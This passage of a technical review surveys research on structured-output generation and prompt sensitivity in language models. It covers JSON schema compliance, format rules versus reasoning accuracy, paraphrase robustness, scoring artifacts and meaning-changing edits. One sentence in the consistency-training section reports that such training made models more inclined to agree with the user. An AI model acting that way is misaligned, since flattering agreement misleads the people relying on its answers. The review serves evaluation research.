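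Small models without such a tool can have trouble with the way a schema is written. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of data extraction from documents, found that the main problem for models with fewer than 4 billion parameters was producing output in the required form. Some copied the schema back instead of filling it in. For the affected models, the failure rate rose from 2–3% on flat schemas to 68–69% on schemas with `$defs`, a keyword for defining a type once and referring to it later. Common software adds this keyword automatically. Developers can avoid the problem by writing out each definition where it applies, so these models seem to have had more trouble with the notation than with the structure it described.

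There is less evidence about formats other than JSON. StructEval, a 2025 benchmark, covers 18 formats. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites an average StructEval score of 75.58 for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started a long dispute by reporting that format rules harm reasoning. They tested five models on three kinds of puzzle: school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K, joining the last letters of a list of names, and keeping track of objects that people swap. These are GSM8K scores for four of the models:

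| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no set schema | JSON with a set schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

In this comparison, the prompt requested the format but no program enforced it, so some of the losses may come from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues found parsing errors in about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K, which could explain most of its drop. They argue that parsing errors are not the main cause in general, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost none and its score still dropped.

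The order of the fields can also matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, every response to the last-letter task put the answer before the reasoning, so the model gave its answer before working it out. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the alternatives and sometimes better. It greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing among 49 possible diseases.

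In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation, and objected mainly that the prompts were not equivalent. One of the prompts for JSON mode told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and a reasoning field before the answer, then reran the tests on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three tasks: 78% vs 77% on GSM8K, 77% vs 73% on last letters and 44% vs 41% on swapped objects.

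The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain there comes from about six of them. Kurt's results are therefore better evidence that enforcement did no harm than that it helped. He also showed how much a score can depend on the method used to extract the answers. On one set of Llama's recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used, and 61% with more flexible patterns.

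Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts and found similar small gains with Llama-3.1-8B. Guidance raised the model's score from 80.1% to 83.8% on GSM8K and by about three points on the other two tasks.

Results from 2026 still differ on how much performance models lose when they must follow an output format, and on why. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on mathematics, science, logic and writing. In the open-weight models, most of the loss came from the request for the format rather than from software blocking tokens that would break it. Most of the recent commercial models lost little or nothing.

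*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open-weight models with their extended reasoning switched off. On 200 GSM8K problems, requesting JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing a grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, in which every tool they tried slightly raised the score of a Llama-3.1-8B model on the same dataset. The effect of enforcement therefore varies, even for one model on one kind of problem. The most likely reasons for the difference are the prompt and the space that the schema leaves for reasoning.

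An output format that leaves no room for reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was nine points lower in JSON mode than with free reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the model had to reply through a function call, it wrote only the function's arguments, with no working, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

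A model can avoid most of this loss by reasoning first and formatting afterwards. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer to the required format, which gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary text alone. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, and also by letting models think at length before writing the structured answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages in one response. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding.

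### Right form, wrong values

Most of these puzzles have a single answer, so they are a weak test of whether a model can fill in a whole record. Singh and colleagues tested this with 21 models in April 2026. Each model received a text, a question and a schema. The benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on text that software extracted from images of documents, and 115 based on meeting transcripts. The models did not receive the images or audio, so the benchmark does not test vision or speech recognition.

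The table shows compliance and value accuracy in percent for six of the models. The averages give more weight to complex schemas.

| Model | Text: compliance | Text: values | Images: compliance | Images: values | Meetings: compliance | Meetings: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 57.5 | 90.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 54.6 | 86.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 23.7 |
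| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 46.6 | 95.6 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 42.7 | 53.9 | 8.8 |

The best value accuracy of any model was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on text from images and 23.7% on meetings. Compliance was nearly perfect only on ordinary text, where the median was 97.5%. On meetings it ranged from 54% to 99%. Invalid outputs score zero, but they explain little of the low value accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 23.7% on meetings, complied on 86.0% of those records, so its accuracy on the compliant ones was about 23.7 / 0.86 = 28%.

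Value accuracy is the share of individual values in the right answer that the model reproduces exactly, each in its proper place:

Value accuracy = number of values that match / number of values in the right answer

One of Singh and colleagues' examples is a record about a film director:

| Field | Right answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | Yes |
| nationality | American | United States | No |
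| is_alive | false | false | Yes |

The model's answer fits the schema perfectly, but its value accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Many people would accept "United States" here.

The measure is also sensitive to order. Suppose a record has five values: Hal Ashby, American, Ciro Ippolito, Italian, and a statement that their nationalities differ. A model that gave the same facts but listed Ippolito first would match only the last value and score 20%. Penalising a different order is reasonable for the turns in a conversation, but not for a list of directors in no particular order.

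These rules affect the meeting records more, because their answers often contain whole phrases. For example, "First of December" scores zero if the answer key has "December 1st". Singh and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, which gives credit for each shared word. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on meetings, about twice its value accuracy, while GLM-4.7 scored only five points above its value accuracy on ordinary text. The 23.7% therefore does not mean that the other 76% of values were false.

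Some of the returned values were wrong, though. In one meeting, the speakers gave the age range of a product's customers as 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35, an error that no schema could catch.

Singh and colleagues attribute part of the decline between sources to noisy text and complicated conversations. But people transcribed the meetings, so speech-recognition errors played no part. The transcripts were also much longer than the Wikipedia passages, at around 7,400 tokens compared with 900, and nearly all had complex schemas. Some questions were more open, such as what the key technical decisions were. People might disagree about which decisions to include, and a different choice would score zero.

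Several choices in the set-up may have affected the scores. Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and set it to the minimum for the other three models. Reasoning might well have helped with the Wikipedia questions, which require a model to combine facts from different paragraphs, though Singh and colleagues argue that extraction needs little reasoning because the answer is already in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted answers for the text records, which human reviewers then accepted or edited, and it checked the answers for the other two sources. Exact matching could favour Gemini 2.5 Flash where its wording survived in the answer key. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose competing extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test.

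### Does enforcing the schema improve the values?

Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and its value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved by similar amounts. But GPT-5.4's compliance fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, although enforcement is supposed to guarantee the output's form. One possible reason is the 2,048-token limit on each output. Enforcement can keep every token valid, but the record will be incomplete if the model reaches the limit before finishing it.

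Tenckhoff and colleagues' much larger test shows the trade-off more clearly. The table gives totals for their 22 open models. The first and last columns count records, while the middle two count errors, and one record can have several.

| Guidance given to the model | Records completely right | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Records that failed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
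| JSON mode, structure not described | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example in the prompt, schema enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated complete failures and more than halved missing items. However, the number of wrong values and extra fields rose by 46%, and slightly fewer records were completely right. Some of the increase in errors is unavoidable, because a record that used to fail entirely can now contain wrong values. But some records also got worse. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which made almost no errors of form without enforcement, went from 433 completely right records to 364.

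Increasing model size at first mainly improved the form of the output. DeepSeek-R1 often left out required fields at 1.5 billion parameters but almost never did at 7 billion or more. Even at 70 billion, it got at least one value wrong in roughly half of the emails. GPT-4o, which Tenckhoff and colleagues included for comparison, did no better overall than Gemma3-27B. The emails were simple, with five to ten fields each. GPT-4o wrote them from finished records, and people then checked the emails.

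### Large schemas and long outputs

Business documents can need far more fields. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 35 PDF documents into JSON. In their scoring, identification codes must match exactly, amounts can differ slightly, and a language model judges whether names and descriptions mean the same thing. It also pairs up the items in lists, so their order does not matter.

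Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output, and the models got just 4.6% of all fields right. That figure is misleading without the breakdown by document type:

| Document | Fields in the schema | Average output, in tokens | Valid outputs | Fields right, counting invalid outputs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 | 90% | 12.5% |
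| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 31 | 3,200 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 24,400 | 0% | 0% |

The financial reports contain 84% of the fields, so they determine most of the overall score. Without them, that score is 28.0%. On the credit agreements, both Claude models scored zero because Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, while the OpenAI and Google models got 81% to 87% of the fields right.

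Ferguson and colleagues also report that 72.9% of fields in the valid outputs were right. But their published counts give 45%, or 844 of about 1,870 fields in the 107 valid outputs, so the 72.9% must leave some fields out. Both figures are hard to interpret because a whole list counts as one field. In the sports results, a few mistakes in a long list of athletes could make the field wrong even when most of the values were correct.

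Output length seems to matter more than nesting depth. The sports schema had the deepest nesting, with six levels, and the highest share of valid outputs. The research papers needed only 16 fields, but one field was a list of references that could have more than 100 entries. With so few documents of each type, it is hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between the types.

The score of zero for financial reports also overstates the difficulty. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the only recorded fault was a comma after the last item, as in the first answer about Alder Falls. A more tolerant parser would have accepted these outputs, so their values could have been scored. Another 19 attempts returned nothing.

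Constrained decoding should prevent stray commas, so Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with each provider's schema enforcement switched on. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, mostly because all three providers rejected the CV schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only part of the prompt. Valid outputs for the other documents fell from 81 to 77, and the financial reports still had none.

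The results for individual models varied widely. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's score from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5's from zero to 32.3%. On credit agreements, GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that tracking the grammar may leave the model less capacity to read the document. This is unlikely because a separate program tracks the grammar. GPT-5 lost 22 fields, and each credit agreement has 13, so two failed documents would be enough to explain the drop.

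## Does rewording the description change the answer?

A camper who wants passages sorted into closure notices and general information could write "Put each passage into one of these two categories" or "Which of these two categories fits each passage?" A paraphrase test keeps the task, inputs and allowed outputs fixed and compares a model's answers across such wordings.

ZEST included reworded task descriptions, and T5 still passed most of the tasks it could do with the original wording. Newer studies try more wordings and examine individual answers as well as scores. Many reword individual questions instead of a description that applies to every input, so their results are less direct evidence about task descriptions.

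### Accuracy can stay level while answers change

Suppose a model sorts ten passages twice, with a different wording each time:

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 70% |
| Wording B | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 70% |

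Accuracy is the same, but four of the ten answers have flipped. In general, if the accuracies are *a* and *b*, the share of items that switch between right and wrong is at least |*a* − *b*| and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. If both accuracies are 70%, between 0% and 60% of the items could switch.

The spread of accuracy across wordings, usually given as a range or standard deviation, helps in comparing models. The share of answers that change matters more to someone who uses individual answers, such as a researcher counting political events. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of items a model gets right under at least one wording (90% in the example) and under every wording (50%). These two figures move further apart as a study adds wordings, so they are hard to compare between studies.

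Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variance of the results into two parts. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Var(*Y*) = Var(average of *Y* for each item) + average of Var(*Y* within each item)

The first part comes from some items being harder than others, and the second from the same item being right under some wordings and wrong under others. In the example, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Four of the ten items are right half the time, with a variance of 0.25 each, so the second part is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 48% of the variance, although it has no effect on accuracy.

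Some answers also change because models often choose their words partly at random. If two runs with the same wording disagree on 6% of items, and two runs with different wordings disagree on 10%, only about four points are due to the wording. Researchers can avoid this randomness by always taking the most probable token, or measure it by repeating each prompt.

### Early findings on format and wording

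The first large studies measured accuracy. Faghih and colleagues report that Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed details such as capital letters, spaces and separators and found differences of up to 76 points, though a difference that large was not typical. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave instruction-tuned models new human-written wordings of their instructions and found that performance consistently fell.

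Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of prompt could change models' rankings as well as their scores, and called for evaluation with many prompts. Such an evaluation reports the average and spread of scores across prompts. A fairly small number of prompts may be enough, since Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, got closely matching results from 12 prompt templates and from more than 100 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

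### How many single answers change

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics, always taking the most probable token. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but results for individual questions varied much more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a majority vote over all the wordings changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by only half a point. Yet for 16.5% of the questions, its answer to the original wording received a different grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) from the majority. For 30.8%, at least two wordings led to different grades.

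Some of this may come from faulty paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, every model, weak or strong, had an average accuracy across the wordings 3 to 6 points lower than on the originals. This pattern would appear if a small share of the paraphrases had lost a necessary detail. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

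Minjoon Choi's *RoParQ* (2025) introduces a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied with the wording. Each question had three wordings, and the model answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if the model was right in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three. About a third of the 31,610 questions met this condition, though one wrong answer out of 24 can be enough to meet it.

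On the general-knowledge questions in this benchmark, the standard deviation of a question's accuracy across its three wordings averaged 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.10 for Llama-3.1-405B and 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were chosen because the smallest model answered them inconsistently, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of size. A more consistent model is also not necessarily more accurate. On the mathematics questions, Mistral-7B was more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B but was right 34% of the time, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

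Even errors that a reader would barely notice can change a model's answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool for making such edits and previews results on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, without naming the models. When "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" became "Which off the following", one answer changed from wind to snow. A doubled space changed another, about which object is opaque, from a brick wall to stained glass. Swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", changed about fifty answers per model but lowered average accuracy by only 0.85 points, or about ten questions, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

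The most direct test of rewording a task description comes from *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which used gemini-3.1-flash-lite to label work tasks by their exposure to automation. GPT-5.4 reworded the instructions three times, keeping the output fields, thresholds and rules. On 1,000 tasks, 11% to 16% of the labels switched between "exposed" and "not exposed". Some of these changes may come from random sampling or from the order of the sections, which the rewordings also changed. In the tests by He and colleagues, reordering a codebook changed many of the small models' answers.

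### Why two wordings can lead to different outputs

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) offer a mathematical account. A language model turns a prompt into a vector *h* and uses it to calculate the probability π(*y* | *h*) that the next token is *y*. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the vectors for two wordings, and Δ*h* the difference between them. If the vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

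log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | *h*₀) · Δ*h*

The gradient ∇log π measures how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the vector changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀)| ≲ ‖∇log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

For example, with a gradient of length 0.03 and vectors 70 apart, the limit is 2.1, so the probability of the right answer could differ by a factor of up to *e*^2.1, or about 8. The actual difference can be smaller. If the two vectors differ in a direction that has no effect on the answer, the dot product is zero and the wording makes no difference.

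Liu and Chu measured both terms in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between vectors grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. By contrast, an image classifier they examined brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

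These distances are not directly comparable because the image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so it may partly reflect vectors that get longer from layer to layer.

The account makes three predictions that can be checked:

- Models with a lower limit should be less sensitive. Within each family, the limit did rise with PromptSensiScore, the average share of wording pairs that disagree on whether an answer is right. With only two or three models per family, this is weak evidence.
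- Removing the difference between the vectors should reduce sensitivity. Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's vector with the other's partway through Qwen1.5-4B. The average difference in log probability on ARC-Challenge fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This is largely unavoidable, because the copied vector carries over what the model has already computed from the other prompt.
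- Edits that move the vector further should do more harm. In most of their tests, typing errors moved it furthest, followed by errors in spacing, case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases.

Brittlebench supports the third prediction with larger models and a different measure. In each category of edit, Romanou and colleagues took the edit that lowered accuracy most and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typing errors and other changes to words lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. Paraphrases lowered it by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models. The eighth, GPT-5, lost 5.7 points with paraphrases and 9.3 with changes to words.

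### Does fine-tuning reduce sensitivity?

Jaekeol Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested rewordings of an accurate task description. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query, with "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" as the only labels. Choi used the models' judgements to rank passages and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it put relevant passages near the top. Across ten wordings, Qwen3-1.7B's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 before fine-tuning.

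Choi then fine-tuned each model with a single fixed instruction, either a short one or a detailed one, and tested it on the same ten wordings, none of which it had trained on. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across wordings:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
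| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger models were less sensitive to rewording. Fine-tuning reduced the spread by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Neither change at 8 billion parameters was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two instructions was. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but unreliable difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

The detailed instruction also defined relevance more strictly, excluding passages that only touch on the subject. Some test wordings simply required the passage to answer the query. The 8-billion-parameter model may therefore have learned a slightly different task.

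A model with a smaller spread may not understand instructions better, because a model that ignored its instructions completely would also be unaffected by their wording. The Sokoban experiment showed that fine-tuning on a fixed prompt can teach a model to ignore part of it. Low sensitivity to paraphrasing is therefore reassuring only if the model still responds when the task itself changes.

### Training for consistency and its costs

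Some methods train for consistency directly. In *RoParQ*, Minjoon Choi fine-tuned models to restate each question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option still fits. On general knowledge, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.16 and slightly raised its accuracy. On mathematics, the model also became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B became more accurate but less consistent on mathematics.

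This method needs the right answers for training. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, avoid that by using the model's own majority answer:

1. The model answers the same item under *V* different prompts.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the target *y*\*. Otherwise, the method skips the item.
3. Training makes *y*\* more likely under every prompt *x*ᵥ by reducing the loss −(1/*V*) Σᵥ log *P*(*y*\* | *x*ᵥ).
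4. A second loss moves the model's output probabilities under the less confident and dissenting prompts towards those under the confident majority.

On 11 datasets, agreement between prompts rose by 11.6% on average and F1 by 8.9%. An earlier method, which uses the model's answers under one prompt to train it under another without first choosing a majority answer, slightly reduced agreement in the same test. The gains often carried over to other datasets. F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test data, and agreement rose in 64. But when most prompts lead to the same wrong answer, training can make the model wrong under all of them.

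Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency more generally. One version of their proposal maximises *L* + λ*C*, where *L* rewards right answers, *C* rewards consistent ones and λ sets the balance. Both terms are needed, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user, so it matters what developers train to stay consistent.

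A user who can't retrain a model can ask the question in several wordings and take a vote among the answers, at several times the cost. Faghih and colleagues found that a vote over their paraphrases seldom beat a single answer to the original question. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% with the vote and 94.0% without it. Voting worked better when each model wrote its own paraphrases.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the test?

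Hua and colleagues argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

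This is strong evidence that scoring caused the extreme results. Careful rules can work as well as a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, results also showed little sensitivity to wording when answers were scored by a program that recognised equivalent expressions.

Hua and colleagues' own data still show individual answers changing between templates. For each of six datasets, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. This happened with 7 of the 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2-9B's accuracy hardly changed, and with 24 of the 50 from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Random sampling cannot be the reason, because the models always chose the most probable token. A change in more than a quarter of the questions is substantial for anyone who relies on single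 answers, although Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of stability.

Scoring by probability can also reward familiarity with the exact words of the options, a weakness that Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) isolated in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had seen the same facts. At one billion parameters, the English model was 5.3 points ahead on a set of science questions when scored by probability, but both models scored about 33% when they had to write their answers. The researchers propose writing several versions of every option and counting the most probable version of each. This reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge to less than a point. They found the same problem in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

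This criticism applies to Liu and Chu, Tran's examples and Jaekeol Choi's ranking test, which all use token probabilities, but not to Faghih and colleagues or *RoParQ*, where the models wrote their answers. Scoring by probability also doesn't always exaggerate sensitivity. On a second task, Jaekeol Choi compared probability scoring with written answers from Qwen3-8B, more than 99.8% of which were valid labels. Fine-tuning seemed to increase sensitivity when it was measured from written answers but not from probabilities, although the differences were only a few thousandths.

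A language model that judges answers also follows instructions, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies the effects of rewording them. Hua and colleagues compared two judges and found nearly identical results for most models, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points with one judge and 2 points with the other.

Paraphrases that alter the task are harder to rule out. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two similar prompts for ranking genes. Each prompt produced nearly the same list on every run, but the two prompts' lists differed, so random sampling did not cause the difference. But the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, and the models may have been right to respond to that.

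### How much remains in frontier models?

Among broad tests of this kind, Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, covers the most recent frontier models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for GPT-5. Both models wrote an answer letter, so scoring by token probability cannot explain GPT-5's loss. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Each test ran only once, so random variation may also have contributed.

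Changes in form, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks, accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in these two models' results and about half in most of the open models. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because they include random variation. Reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust, reducing its average loss from typing errors, missing words or extra spaces from 2.8 points to 2.4.

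*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 choices, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It ran every version four times, whereas Brittlebench did not repeat its prompts. Rewording the choices had no reliable effect on how often the models put the living subject first, though this overall rate can stay level while individual answers change.

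OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these results do not show how sensitive the new ones are to rewording. Anyone who uses a model to label data can check this by labelling a sample twice with the same prompt and once with a reworded one. If the reworded prompt changes many more labels than the repeat does, the results depend on the wording.

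## Does a small edit that changes the task change the answer?

A model that ignores its task description gives the same answers when the description is paraphrased, so researchers also need to test small edits to the wording that change the task.

Suppose a camper's documents state that Elk Flats allows dogs and Bear Creek bans them. The description is "List the campgrounds that allow dogs", and the model correctly answers Elk Flats. A paraphrase would be "Which campgrounds allow dogs? List them." A meaning-changing edit replaces one word: "List the campgrounds that ban dogs." The model can respond in four ways:

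| Answer to the paraphrase | Answer to the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Elk Flats | Bear Creek | The model uses the word that changed |
| Elk Flats | Elk Flats | The model ignores that word, and perhaps the whole description |
| Bear Creek | Bear Creek | Any new wording can alter the answer, so the right answer to the edit may be luck |
| Bear Creek | Elk Flats | The answer depends on the wording but not on its meaning |

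A paraphrase test cannot distinguish the first pattern from the second. ZEST's semantic flips were an early attempt to do so, but T5's low score on them could also mean that the flipped questions were harder.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, replaced the whole instruction instead of one word. The task was always textual entailment, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, but only some of their templates asked for it:

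| Template | What stands between the premise and the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Given between 4 and 256 labelled examples, they learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the examples already show the task and the instruction can add little.

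The zero-shot results avoid this problem, but GPT-3 and the models without instruction tuning scored barely above chance, so only the T0 family gave useful results. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. Even so, it scored 78% on the entailment test RTE when told to judge whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model following that instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

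Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on crowdworkers, using sentence pairs for which entailment and the misleading task had opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence stated that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second that a female rabbit is a buck. The answer is no if the task is to judge entailment, but yes if it is to judge whether the sentences share many words.

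When the instruction was irrelevant, both people and models usually judged entailment anyway, so good performance with irrelevant templates does not show that a model reads instructions differently from a person. When the instruction was misleading, people did the task they were given, but T0++ and Flan-T5, both with 11 billion parameters, tended to judge entailment whatever the instruction was, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but inconsistent. When told to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the entailment answer on all five test items, while the people gave it on none.

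### One changed word in a coding problem

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, made much smaller edits to 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. In the first series of prompts, they had Claude Sonnet 4 change one important word, such as "max" to "min", and repeat this up to ten times, with the edits accumulating. Two other series deleted words or replaced ordinary terms with obscure jargon. Six models wrote 11,853 Python solutions, 3,861 of them for the first series. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking.

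Ismailov and Asanova ran every solution on the tests for the original problem. After a flip, a solution that still passes has probably solved the old problem. The table shows the percentage that passed:

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85 | 65 |
| Jargon added | 56 | 46 |
| Key word flipped | 46 | 34 |

When the function name was kept, 54% of solutions to the flipped problems failed the old tests. The paper's abstract presents this as the share that reacted to the edit, which is inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that fewer than half of the models adapt. Ismailov and Asanova had no tests for the flipped problems, so neither figure measures how many solutions were right. The models also failed on 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. If the same share of all solutions to the flipped problems failed for reasons unrelated to the edit,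 only about 39% to 46% would have reacted to it.

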